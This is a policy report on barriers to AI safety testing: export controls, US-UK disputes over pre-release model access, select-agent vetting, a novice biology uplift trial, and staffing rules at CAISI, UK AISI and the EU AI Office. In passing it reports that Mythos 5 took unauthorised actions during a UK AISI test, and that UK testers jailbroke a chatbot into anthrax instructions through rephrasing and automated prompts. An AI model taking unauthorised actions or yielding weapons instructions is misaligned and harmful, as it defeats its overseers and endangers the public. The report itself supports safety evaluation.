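Before June 2026, the government's main attempt to apply export controls to AI models focused on their weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and created a new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule remained formally in place for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

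BIS formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new regulation also removes entry 4E091, and lists neither a replacement for that entry nor a control on access to models among the main changes. So the control list no longer has an entry written for model weights. A company may still need a licence to share weights with a foreign employee if BIS sends it a letter requiring one, or if the weights count as controlled technology on some other ground.

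The November regulation does cover remote use of chips. It requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This avoids the problem with the Anthropic letter because the licence applies to shipping a physical chip, which is clearly an export. BIS cannot easily do the same for a model that never leaves an American server.

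Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary entry on the control list, stating which technical abilities bring a model under control. This would be fairer than secret letters to single companies, because developers could find out before a launch whether their foreign staff would need licences, and apply in time. They could also game a published threshold more easily than a secret one, but that risk seems acceptable when the rule decides who may work.

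### Britain's request for an exemption

In June, Anthropic switched off the two models for everyone, including British users. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Sir Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, citing the Telegraph, quotes an unnamed source who saw "zero chance" of special treatment. It adds that American officials thought any relaxation was more likely to apply to the whole world than to allies alone.

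The British government denied that Starmer had sought an exemption, according to the investment-news article *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (Miller, 2026). The accounts do not strictly contradict each other, since officials could have raised the matter without the Prime Minister doing so. On 30 June the department lifted the control for everyone at once, as the Telegraph's sources had predicted.

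The directive also cancelled an offer of access to Mythos that Anthropic had made to the European Union days earlier, in early June, after weeks of negotiation. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

### Why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

Officials can also limit who gets access to a model without using export law. In June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. In September, it was unclear whether a similar request had shut out UK AISI.

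Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved Glasswing partners. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received it for testing before the launch, although comparable American organisations had. The institute later confirmed that it had not had access, writing in a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" at the time of release. ENISA did not have it either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

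A spokesperson for Britain's Cabinet Office also confirmed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at about the same time. If Washington already had a policy in late August of keeping every new model from British testers, OpenAI was not following it.

Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision. Politico, citing two anonymous sources, one of them a senior US official, reported later in September that the White House had asked developers to hold new models back from UK AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that by 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the American request caused the Mythos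 5.1 refusal, but cites no document or named official for this.

Pressure from the White House is the most likely explanation, given the two sources and the exclusion of every foreign organisation, but it remains an inference. Anthropic may instead have decided for itself, after June, that giving its strongest hacking model to a foreign government was likely to annoy Washington. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* also reports that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations in August, after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a UK AISI test. A pause alone would not explain why American testers got the new model and British ones didn't.

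### Access restored

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had worked with Washington and the developers to "retain" access before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also reported that the institute would keep its access to the two companies' models. Bloomberg's account, in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, calls the news a reversal of an American policy. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

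If Britain had to work with the American government to keep its access, the United States probably had some influence over that access. Narayan did not list all the models being tested, so it is unclear whether the institute received Mythos 5.1. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

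British access depends on voluntary agreements, and critics disagree about how to respond. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington now treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and he called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The October announcement counts somewhat against him, though one reversal is weak evidence about the next two years. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so keeping a model from it removes some of the best testers available.

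Mandatory testing would not fully solve the problem. The EU already has such a law, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the AI Office's powers under it to demand information, evaluate models and appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. But if the Commerce Department required a licence for all foreign access, as it did in June, an American developer could face a European order to provide a model and an American order to withhold it. The developer would probably obey the American order, because its staff, servers and weights are mostly in the United States.

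## Security checks for laboratory work with dangerous pathogens

The rules on secrets, exports and model access apply to evaluators who work at a computer. Some uplift studies also involve laboratory work. If a study uses select agents (the pathogens and toxins on the US control list), everyone who could get hold of them needs an FBI security risk assessment. Most foreign scientists can pass this check more easily than they can get a security clearance. But the check is very hard to combine with an experiment on beginners, and the largest published trial used harmless materials.

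### How a person gets approval

The Federal Select Agent Program registers institutions before it approves people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service run it jointly. A scientist can't apply alone; a registered institution has to decide that she has a legitimate need for the agent and put her forward through its "Responsible Official", who deals with the programme on its behalf. An AI company without a registered laboratory would have to register one or work with a partner that has one. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration carries up to five years in prison.

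The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* describes the application process. The Responsible Official submits the scientist's details, and the programme issues her an identifying number. She completes a form, the official signs it, and the institution sends it with two sets of fingerprints directly to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group. The programme returns any form sent to it by mistake, which delays the start of the check.

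The FBI searches records electronically and doesn't conduct the interviews that a Top Secret investigation requires. According to its *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), analysts search criminal, immigration and terrorism databases, mental-health records held by the military and veterans' departments, Canadian police data and the bureau's classified files. They report whether the scientist falls into a prohibited category, and the CDC or the Agriculture Department then grants or denies access.

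Under section 73.10 of title 42 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*), a person has access to a select agent if she possesses it or is able to gain possession of it, so someone who only carries samples down a corridor needs approval. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, an unapproved visitor may enter the laboratory if an approved escort stays with her and she can't reach the agents. An unapproved AI researcher could therefore watch an experiment but not take part in it.

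Approval lasts for up to three years, during which the FBI receives an automatic notice if the scientist is arrested. The FBI also enrols every foreign-born applicant in a Homeland Security service that sends an alert when a later entry in the department's biometric database matches the applicant. As worded, this includes applicants who have since become American citizens.

A scientist approved at one registered institution can work at another without a new check once the two institutions have arranged it. A testing team that needs an approved scientist quickly could therefore borrow one from another institution.

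Some agents require further checks. In 2012 the US government created a "Tier 1" category for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or other devastating effects. It includes the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia. The rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (Federal Register, 2012), requires institutions to assess staff before giving them access to these agents and to monitor them afterwards. An employer can therefore refuse access to a scientist who has passed the FBI check.

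### Whom the law excludes

Section 175b of title 18 of the U.S. Code lists the "restricted persons" who may not possess select agents. The list covers anyone convicted of or under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users and immigrants without lawful status. It also covers people formally judged mentally unfit or committed to a mental institution, people dishonourably discharged from the US armed forces, and members or agents of terrorist organisations. A restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent faces up to ten years in prison.

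The nationality rule excludes nationals of countries that the State Department has found to support international terrorism repeatedly, unless they have a green card. It also excludes anyone who acts for the government of such a country. Iran has long been on the State Department's list. A Chinese virologist on a work visa can get approval because China is not on it.

Beyond the list, officials may refuse someone whom a law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation or of being a foreign agent. They may also refuse someone when public health and safety require it. A refused applicant has 180 days to appeal and remains excluded in the meantime.

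The table compares this check with a clearance.

| Applicant | Security clearance | Select-agent approval |
|---|---|---|
| British virologist on a US work visa | Not eligible, apart from the narrow exception for non-citizens | Eligible |
| Iranian virologist with a green card | Not eligible, apart from the same exception | Eligible |
| Iranian virologist with asylum but no green card | Not eligible, apart from the same exception | Excluded |
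| American with a brother in a Chinese military laboratory | Officials weigh the tie and may refuse | The tie alone does not exclude her |
| American with a 20-year-old conviction for a serious crime | Officials weigh how long ago it happened | Excluded |
| American who used cannabis six months ago | Officials weigh how recent the use was | Excluded |

Export law treats an Iranian with asylum as a US person, so he may read a controlled document about growing a listed pathogen. But the laboratory security check bars him from handling the pathogen until he has a green card. For Americans with old convictions, the check is also stricter than a security clearance.

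Cannabis probably excludes more young scientists than any other item on the list. The FBI treats use within the past year as disqualifying.

The applicant must be physically in the United States and have a valid visa or green card. A work permit alone isn't enough. A virologist in London therefore can't get approval before she travels, although her hosts can ask for a faster check. The regulation allows this for good cause, such as an emergency, national security or "a short term visit by a prominent researcher".

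### Numbers, refusals and waiting times

The Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered institutions in its annual report for 2024. About 36% were academic and 17% commercial, and 52% were registered for Tier 1 agents. There were 8,902 active security risk assessments, and the programme denied access to 18 people. CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* still listed this as the latest annual report in mid-2026.

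Refusals have always been rare. By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments since the scheme began and found 500 people restricted, about 0.6% of the total. The total includes renewals and so counts many people several times, which means the share of applicants found restricted is higher. The list of exclusions is also public, so people who know they will fail have little reason to apply.

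The FBI was monitoring 10,736 people in July 2024, about 1,800 more than the number in the programme's annual report. The FBI's total may count some people twice, because it adds separate figures for the CDC and the Agriculture Department.

There seems to be no current public average for how long the check takes, and the annual report's key statistics give no processing times. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* describes delays in the scheme's first years. In late 2003 the FBI replaced its temporary staff with nine permanent employees, and its capacity fell from about 1,200 checks a month to 500. The FBI also had trouble getting records for applicants with criminal histories or mental-health issues. The capacity figures are too old to plan with, but missing records could plausibly still slow a case.

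The two main legal texts show no recent tightening for foreign nationals. As of mid-August 2026, the regulation had not been amended since January 2017. The official edition of section 175b from September 2025 lists no amendment after 2019. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) notes in its summary of inspection times that a lapse in federal funding in autumn 2025 affected both departments that run the programme. The summary covers reports on laboratories, so it doesn't show whether checks on people slowed down.

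### A trial with 153 beginners

The best public evidence on laboratory uplift comes from a trial that used no select agents, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers.

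The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The organisers gave participants goals, equipment and safety training, but no protocols. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

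Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). With only nine successes, AI could have seriously reduced a beginner's chances or more than doubled them.

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

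They then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Other results also suggest that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. But for DNA assembly, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

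I read this as fairly good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, and as weak evidence about anything smaller. We can infer much less from it about current models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out during the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to participants only four days before it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

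### Approvals and screening in the trial

A private ethics board, the Advarra Institutional Review Board, approved the protocol and every amendment. The paper's acknowledgements list two members of an institutional biosafety committee but don't describe what the committee reviewed. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design, considered the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board.

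The paper describes no criminal-record check or nationality requirement for participants. They had to be adults, speak enough English to follow safety instructions, be free for the whole study and have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The organisers excluded anyone who couldn't complete safety training or wouldn't accept random assignment or the rules.

Nobody needed an FBI check because none of the materials were on the select-agent list. The cells had tested negative for human pathogens, and the bacteria and virus were kinds that don't cause disease. The organisers also kept the tasks biologically separate so that their products would not combine into something dangerous.

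### The same trial with a select agent

If the organisers had used a listed pathogen, they would have needed a registered laboratory and FBI approval for all 153 participants. That is roughly four times the number of people with active assessments at the average registered institution, which has about 39. The two coordinators who collected samples would have needed approval too. For a Tier 1 agent, the institution would also have had to assess every student's suitability and monitor them for eight weeks.

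The check would also have excluded students who had used cannabis in the past year, those with serious convictions and some foreign nationals. Those who remained might have been more cautious than the original group, and some people would have dropped out during the wait.

A more basic obstacle is section 73.10, which requires everyone with access to have "appropriate education, training, and/or experience" to handle the agent. The trial needed people without that experience. The organisers could train them first, but would then be testing people who already had some of the skills the AI was supposed to supply.

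A trial could avoid the need to approve beginners by having them give instructions while an approved technician does the work. A beginner who is escorted and can't reach the agent needs no approval. Such a trial could test whether AI helps someone plan, but it would leave out the manual skill that laboratory trials are meant to measure, and a good technician might correct the beginner's mistakes without saying so.

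It is also an offence to possess any biological agent, listed or not, of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose such as genuine research doesn't reasonably justify. An honest uplift study should qualify as research, but its organisers would have to defend their choice of agent and the amount they keep. Work with smallpox virus is lawful only when done by or under the authority of the Health Secretary, so no private study could use it.

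### What harmless substitutes can show

Many laboratory skills are the same for any organism. A person who can't measure small volumes accurately or keep cells free of contamination will struggle with a harmless virus as well as a dangerous one. A trial with substitutes can therefore show whether AI helps beginners acquire these skills. It can also show where they get stuck, which a written test does poorly. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair even though the virus is harmless.

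The success rates are harder to apply to dangerous pathogens. These agents vary in how difficult they are to grow, and the people handling them must avoid infecting themselves. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A beginner working alone would therefore probably succeed less often than the trial's participants.

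Using substitutes for dangerous pathogens could bias the estimate of AI's contribution in either direction. A model may give more accurate advice about a common laboratory virus than about a rare pathogen, which would make AI look more useful in the trial than it would be to an attacker. But the group without AI was helped by instructional videos, which are plentiful for common techniques. If such videos are scarce for a dangerous agent, AI could make a larger difference there. The trial used only one set of materials, so we can't tell from it which way the bias runs.

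Tests with substitutes also provide little evidence about a model's safeguards, because a public model might help with a harmless virus but refuse to discuss a listed one. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by using models without safety classifiers. That is sensible for measuring ability, but their results don't show how much help an ordinary customer would get.

### Whether to test closer to real agents

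The argument for using materials closer to real agents in trials is that governments and companies have to make decisions about real agents. If every trial uses harmless materials, companies can dismiss worrying results, and critics reassuring ones, as irrelevant to weapons. Some evidence on how well substitutes predict performance with real agents would make the cheaper trials more useful.

The argument against a trial with real agents is mainly about safety. In 2024, registered laboratories, whose staff have approval and training, reported 273 releases of select agents. None caused illness or spread outside a laboratory, but beginners without guidance would presumably have more accidents. In the Hong trial, so few participants passed the first exercise, measuring small volumes of liquid, that the organisers added an easier standard for moving on the second day. A trial with real agents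 would also teach dangerous skills to dozens of people, and its records would be more sensitive and more likely to fall under export controls.

I think the case against is much stronger for beginners. The legal barriers are a nuisance to a study of this kind, but ordinary caution would also weigh against it. An eight-week trial misses a 30-day testing window even if nobody needs a security check, so speed is not the deciding factor.

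Researchers could close part of the gap more safely. They could run the same trial with several harmless organisms that vary in how hard they are to work with, and see whether AI's effect changes. Specialists who have handled both harmless and dangerous agents could judge how much harder the dangerous ones are at each stage. A registered laboratory could also study whether AI helps its own approved scientists with work they already do. That would be evidence about trained insiders rather than beginners, but insiders are also a serious risk.

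About 94% of participants in the Hong trial failed to complete the core tasks with harmless materials. A more difficult and dangerous agent would mostly have produced more failures and little new information about AI. This argument will be weaker if beginners using newer models start to succeed, so the most useful next step is probably to repeat the harmless trial with current models and more participants.

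## Citizenship and vetting at government testing institutes

Employment at CAISI requires US citizenship, according to NIST's page *Careers at CAISI*, updated on 30 September 2026. CAISI therefore cannot employ a British virologist on a work visa to test a chatbot's answers about anthrax bacteria, even though the FBI could approve her to handle the bacteria in an American laboratory. UK AISI, which does similar work in London, encourages people of any nationality to apply.

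Executive Order 11935, issued in 1976, reserves most ordinary US civil-service jobs, whether or not they involve AI, for citizens and nationals. Agencies can generally make an exception only when they can't find a qualified citizen, so CAISI would have to hire almost entirely from citizens even if none of its work were secret. A green card is enough under export law, but a foreign chemist who holds one still generally can't be hired by CAISI.

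The rule covers only employment. CAISI also works with outside collaborators, so a foreign specialist could perhaps advise it or work for one of its contractors, if export law allows her to read the material.

### CAISI's job notices

Four of CAISI's job notices show that it treats some testing posts as secret work and others as ordinary research.

NIST's job notice *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, published on 1 May 2026, required applicants to hold a current TS/SCI clearance, meaning Top Secret with access to compartmented intelligence, because the work needed "immediate access to classified intelligence". The biologist would design and run tests of language models, coordinate them with other agencies and build a network of outside scientists. One job board lists the employer as a Navy command, evidently by mistake, since the text describes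 a post at CAISI. The copy of the notice on a second job site has the same clearance requirement.

NIST set the same condition for a specialist in offensive hacking, who would compare models' capabilities with real attackers' methods and brief senior security officials on the results.

The other two notices list no clearance among their qualifications. NIST wanted a scientist to test specialised biological models, such as protein-design tools, and an engineer for the Frontier Assessment team, which measures general abilities and helps other teams with cyber, biological and chemical risks. Federal notices can also state a clearance requirement in their summary fields, so these jobs may still have required one. But neither notice contains the condition about immediate access to intelligence.

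The difference seems to depend on how closely each post is tied to the intelligence agencies. The scientist testing protein-design tools works mainly with public models and data, while the hacking specialist has to know how foreign attackers operate. The biologist's post is less clear-cut because it combines intelligence work with much ordinary science.

### What "current" does to the field

Requiring a "current" clearance excludes many Americans who would pass vetting easily. For example, CAISI would not consider a university virologist for this post if she had never done classified work and so had no clearance, even though it would be an obvious sponsor for one.

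The biologist also needed at least a year's experience applying biology or a related field to security evaluations of AI systems. Most of that work is only a few years old, and much of it is done at companies and contractors whose staff need no clearance. People who meet both conditions probably come mainly from intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories, defence contractors and CAISI itself. NIST advertised the post under a special hiring authority for occupations in which it has "a severe shortage of candidates", and the clearance condition must have made the shortage worse.

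CAISI had reasons to want someone who could start immediately. Four days after the notice appeared, the Commerce Department announced the centre's new agreements on classified testing. A 206-day wait for a clearance would also use up about a seventh of a four-year appointment, the maximum for a post like the hacking specialist's.

But during the wait, the biologist could have written questions from published science, recruited outside experts and represented the centre at academic meetings. Other parts of NIST hire people before they are cleared. In a notice for a research-security specialist, NIST required the successful applicant to "obtain and maintain" a Top Secret clearance, wording that allows for someone who doesn't yet have one.

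CAISI would probably have done better to advertise the biologist's post in the same way. It would have lost some months of classified work, but it could have recruited from most of the country's virologists. The case is weaker for the hacking specialist, whom the centre needs mainly for knowing how attackers operate, because people tend to learn that in cleared jobs.

It is unclear whether CAISI filled either post. By 30 September, none of its six teams, including the chemical and biological team and the cyber team, was hiring.

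### What UK AISI asks for

The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* advertised a post, with a deadline of 19 July 2026, on the team that tests models' chemical and biological abilities. The manager would plan research with the team's scientists and run joint technical work with the Ministry of Defence, its science laboratory and the UK Health Security Agency. The manager would also work out what access the team needs to classified computers. Applicants had to be comfortable "working within classified constraints" but did not need a clearance when they applied.

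The institute made the appointment conditional on SC and offered to sponsor the successful candidate's clearance. It listed existing SC or DV clearance only as something strong candidates might also have. The post is for a research manager rather than a biologist, so it is not exactly comparable to the one in CAISI's notice. Still, both jobs involve working between a weapons-testing team and the security services, and people without clearance could apply for the British one.

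The British and American institutes also have different nationality rules. Under the standard civil-service rules, most British government jobs are open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and to many Europeans with settled status. UK AISI encourages people outside these groups to apply and says it may be able to offer them jobs. Xander Davies, an American, leads its red team, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The equivalent job at CAISI requires US citizenship.

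The residence requirement is often harder to meet than the citizenship one. The institute applies the usual five years of UK residence for SC and ten for DV, and it may also require DV of the Chem-Bio manager. A British citizen who has spent the past six years at a university in Boston may struggle more than a Brazilian who has lived in London since 2020. Neither can know in advance whether officials will use their discretion to help them.

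Only some posts at the institute need SC. All recruits undergo a criminal-record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which mainly confirms identity, employment history and the right to work. The institute also strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, the next level up. It states higher requirements only for particular jobs, such as the Chem-Bio post.

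It is less clear which other teams require SC or DV. In January 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, listed ten vacancies, including leaders for its tests of cyber misuse and of models' safeguards. The list does not mention nationality or clearance, but it only summarises each post and directs applicants to the full advertisements.

Some of the institute's weapons-related work doesn't require secrecy. The institute let The New York Times describe how four testers got a chatbot to give instructions for producing anthrax, first by asking in various ways and then by sending it thousands of automated prompts. The newspaper withheld only the model's name. A specialist in attacking safeguards can do this kind of testing without a clearance, but someone with the right biological knowledge still has to judge whether the instructions would work.

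UK AISI gets some of its security expertise by recruiting people who already work for the state. Its roughly 100 employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously a senior AI official at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. The institute also takes people on secondment, who remain employed by their home organisation. Secondees from intelligence agencies probably arrive with a DV clearance, and if enough staff hold one, the institute has less need to require it of every biologist it hires.

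### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, follows the EU's employment rules. These require temporary and contract staff to be citizens of a member state unless the hiring authority allows an exception. This is looser than CAISI's rule, since it admits citizens of 27 countries, but stricter than UK AISI's. Since Brexit, a British chemist would need an exception.

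Foreign experts can also join the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent specialists that advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Implementing Regulation 2025/454, adopted by the Commission in March 2025, reserves roughly four-fifths of the places for nationals of the EU and associated countries in the European Economic Area. That leaves about a dozen places for experts from the rest of the world, including Britain and the United States, whose scientists have done much of the testing so far.

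The AI Office also buys testing from outside contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, part of it on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Eligibility under EU procurement rules generally depends on where the bidding organisation is established, not on the nationality of its staff. Unless the contract added a security condition, a European contractor could therefore probably use a British virologist whom the AI Office could not easily employ.

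If the work involves EU information classified as Confidential or higher, each person needs a clearance based on vetting by their own government, so two scientists on the same contract may wait very different lengths of time.

The table compares the requirements for staff at the three bodies.

| Post | Who may apply | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, lead biologist for tests of language models | US citizens | Current TS/SCI |
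| CAISI, offensive-hacking specialist | US citizens | Current TS/SCI |
| CAISI, tester of biological AI models | US citizens | None among the listed qualifications |
| CAISI, Frontier Assessment engineer | US citizens | None among the listed qualifications |
| UK AISI, Chem-Bio programme manager | Any nationality, case by case | SC before appointment, with sponsorship; possibly DV |
| EU AI Office, temporary or contract staff | EU citizens, with exceptions | National vetting if the work needs classified EU information |

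### Foreign scientists at NIST and the weapons laboratories

The rule on federal jobs has never excluded all foreign scientists from American government laboratories. NIST has long hosted them as guest researchers, who use its facilities without becoming federal employees. The research-security specialist in the notice mentioned earlier would examine such collaborations for weaknesses. A guest researcher could in principle help CAISI with unclassified methods, such as the statistics used in scoring, but would have no right to classified material and would need export clearance for some unclassified material.

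The three nuclear weapons laboratories, which could host classified AI testing if CAISI's role shrinks, are more open to some foreigners than CAISI is. Contractors run them for the Energy Department, so their employees are not federal civil servants and the 1976 order doesn't apply. Los Alamos, for example, can employ a British physicist on unclassified research. The department reviews foreign nationals before giving them access to its sites, with closer review for people from countries it considers sensitive.

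The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories and production plants. The ban took effect in April 2025. The Energy Department can waive it for an individual but must justify the waiver to Congress.

A British virologist might therefore evaluate a model at Lawrence Livermore using only unclassified material, even though CAISI could not employ her. Her results could be used in a classified assessment that she would never see. A Chinese virologist with the same skills would need a waiver even to work there, and officials seem unlikely to seek one for routine AI testing.

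### Do looser rules explain Britain's larger team?

Britain has the larger institute and the looser nationality rule, though the rule may not explain the difference in size. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, puts UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's. The New York Times' figure of about 100 people at UK AISI therefore implies roughly 30 at CAISI, the American centre.

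Funding explains the gap more simply. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts it at about eight times. The ratios differ mainly because AP counts only the money that Congress provides each year, whereas Transformer adds half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, bringing CAISI's total to $15 million. By either count, UK AISI has roughly $80–90 million a year.

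The British institute therefore has about six times CAISI's budget but only three times its staff. It spends perhaps $850,000 per employee, compared with $500,000 at CAISI. Much of this money goes to computing, outside research and contractors rather than salaries, and the staff numbers are rough. But the British institute has fewer people for its money than CAISI, which is the opposite of what one would expect if loose nationality rules had given it an unusually large team.

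Pay explains less of the difference than one might expect. UK AISI offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, which combines ordinary civil-service pay with a large technical allowance. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The £145,000 maximum is about $195,000, almost the same as the maximum for CAISI's biologist post, but the American post's minimum is considerably higher.

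Still, the same salary is less attractive in America. CAISI has offices in Washington and San Francisco, where it competes for staff with companies a few streets away that can pay many times as much. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. UK AISI has the same problem, but many of its staff turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies to work there, presumably for reasons such as early access to models and a government that wanted to hear from them.

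CAISI has had much less political support. In April the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor left after about three months. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information.

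Britain handled a similar tie to Anthropic differently. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early investor in the company and sold his stake after joining. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. An engineer choosing between the two institutes would notice that Britain, unlike the other government, finds a way to keep people with industry experience instead of getting rid of them.

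The citizenship rule is also unlikely to explain the hiring freeze at CAISI. The rule was in force throughout, but CAISI was advertising for specialists in the spring and had stopped by the end of September. The leadership turmoil is a more likely cause.

Citizenship rules affect which experts an institute can hire more than how many. The United States has far more AI specialists than Britain and can find 30 good ones among its citizens without much difficulty. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. But for a narrow skill, such as experience with a particular family of viruses, the best available person may well be foreign. Britain can at least consider that person, and it would have lost the leader of its red team under the American rule.

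The evidence on results points the same way but is weak. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The British testers might be better, or there might be more of them. CAISI may also have reported its findings privately, and we can't tell how much it found in classified tests. There seem to be no public figures on the share of UK AISI's staff who are foreign, or on how long either institute takes to fill a post. Those figures would test the claim about nationality much better than comparing how many published vulnerabilities each institute found.

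The American rule would matter more if CAISI grew. The House bill that would give the centre a permanent legal basis provides $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. At CAISI's present spending per person, $20 million would support about 40 staff and $100 million about 200. CAISI could probably find 40 suitable citizens easily, but finding 200 would be much harder, especially if it required many of them to already hold a TS/SCI clearance.

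## How AI companies vet and hire evaluators

CAISI can reject a chemist because she has a green card rather than American citizenship, but an AI company would usually break the law by doing the same. The company must still keep some test material from employees on work visas, and it also faces the risk that anyone it hires, citizen or not, might steal its secrets.

### What an employer may require

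Section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code bars employers with more than three staff from rejecting citizens, green-card holders or refugees because of their citizenship status. Unless a law or government contract requires a citizen, an employer may prefer one only when two candidates are equally qualified, which is rare among specialists in weapons-related science.

Green-card holders lose this statute's protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, although export law still treats them as US persons. An AI company could then reject a virologist in this position for not being a citizen without breaking the statute, even though export law would let it show him every export-controlled document it has.

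A company may decline to hire people on work visas for jobs that need an export licence, but it may not refuse everyone born in China, because the ban on national-origin discrimination protects all applicants, including Americans. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main law against such discrimination, makes an exception when a statute or executive order imposes a national-security requirement, such as a clearance, that the applicant hasn't met.

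The Justice Department confirmed in an April 2023 fact sheet that neither the EAR nor the ITAR requires or allows employers to limit jobs to citizens.

In 2019 Honda Aircraft agreed to pay $44,626 after the Justice Department found that it had published at least 25 job notices limited to citizens, or to citizens and green-card holders. The company had misunderstood the export rules. An AI company advertising for a biosecurity specialist could easily make the same mistake, as these invented examples illustrate.

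| Wording of the notice | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| "US citizens only, because the work involves export-controlled information" | Unlawful, because export law doesn't require citizenship |
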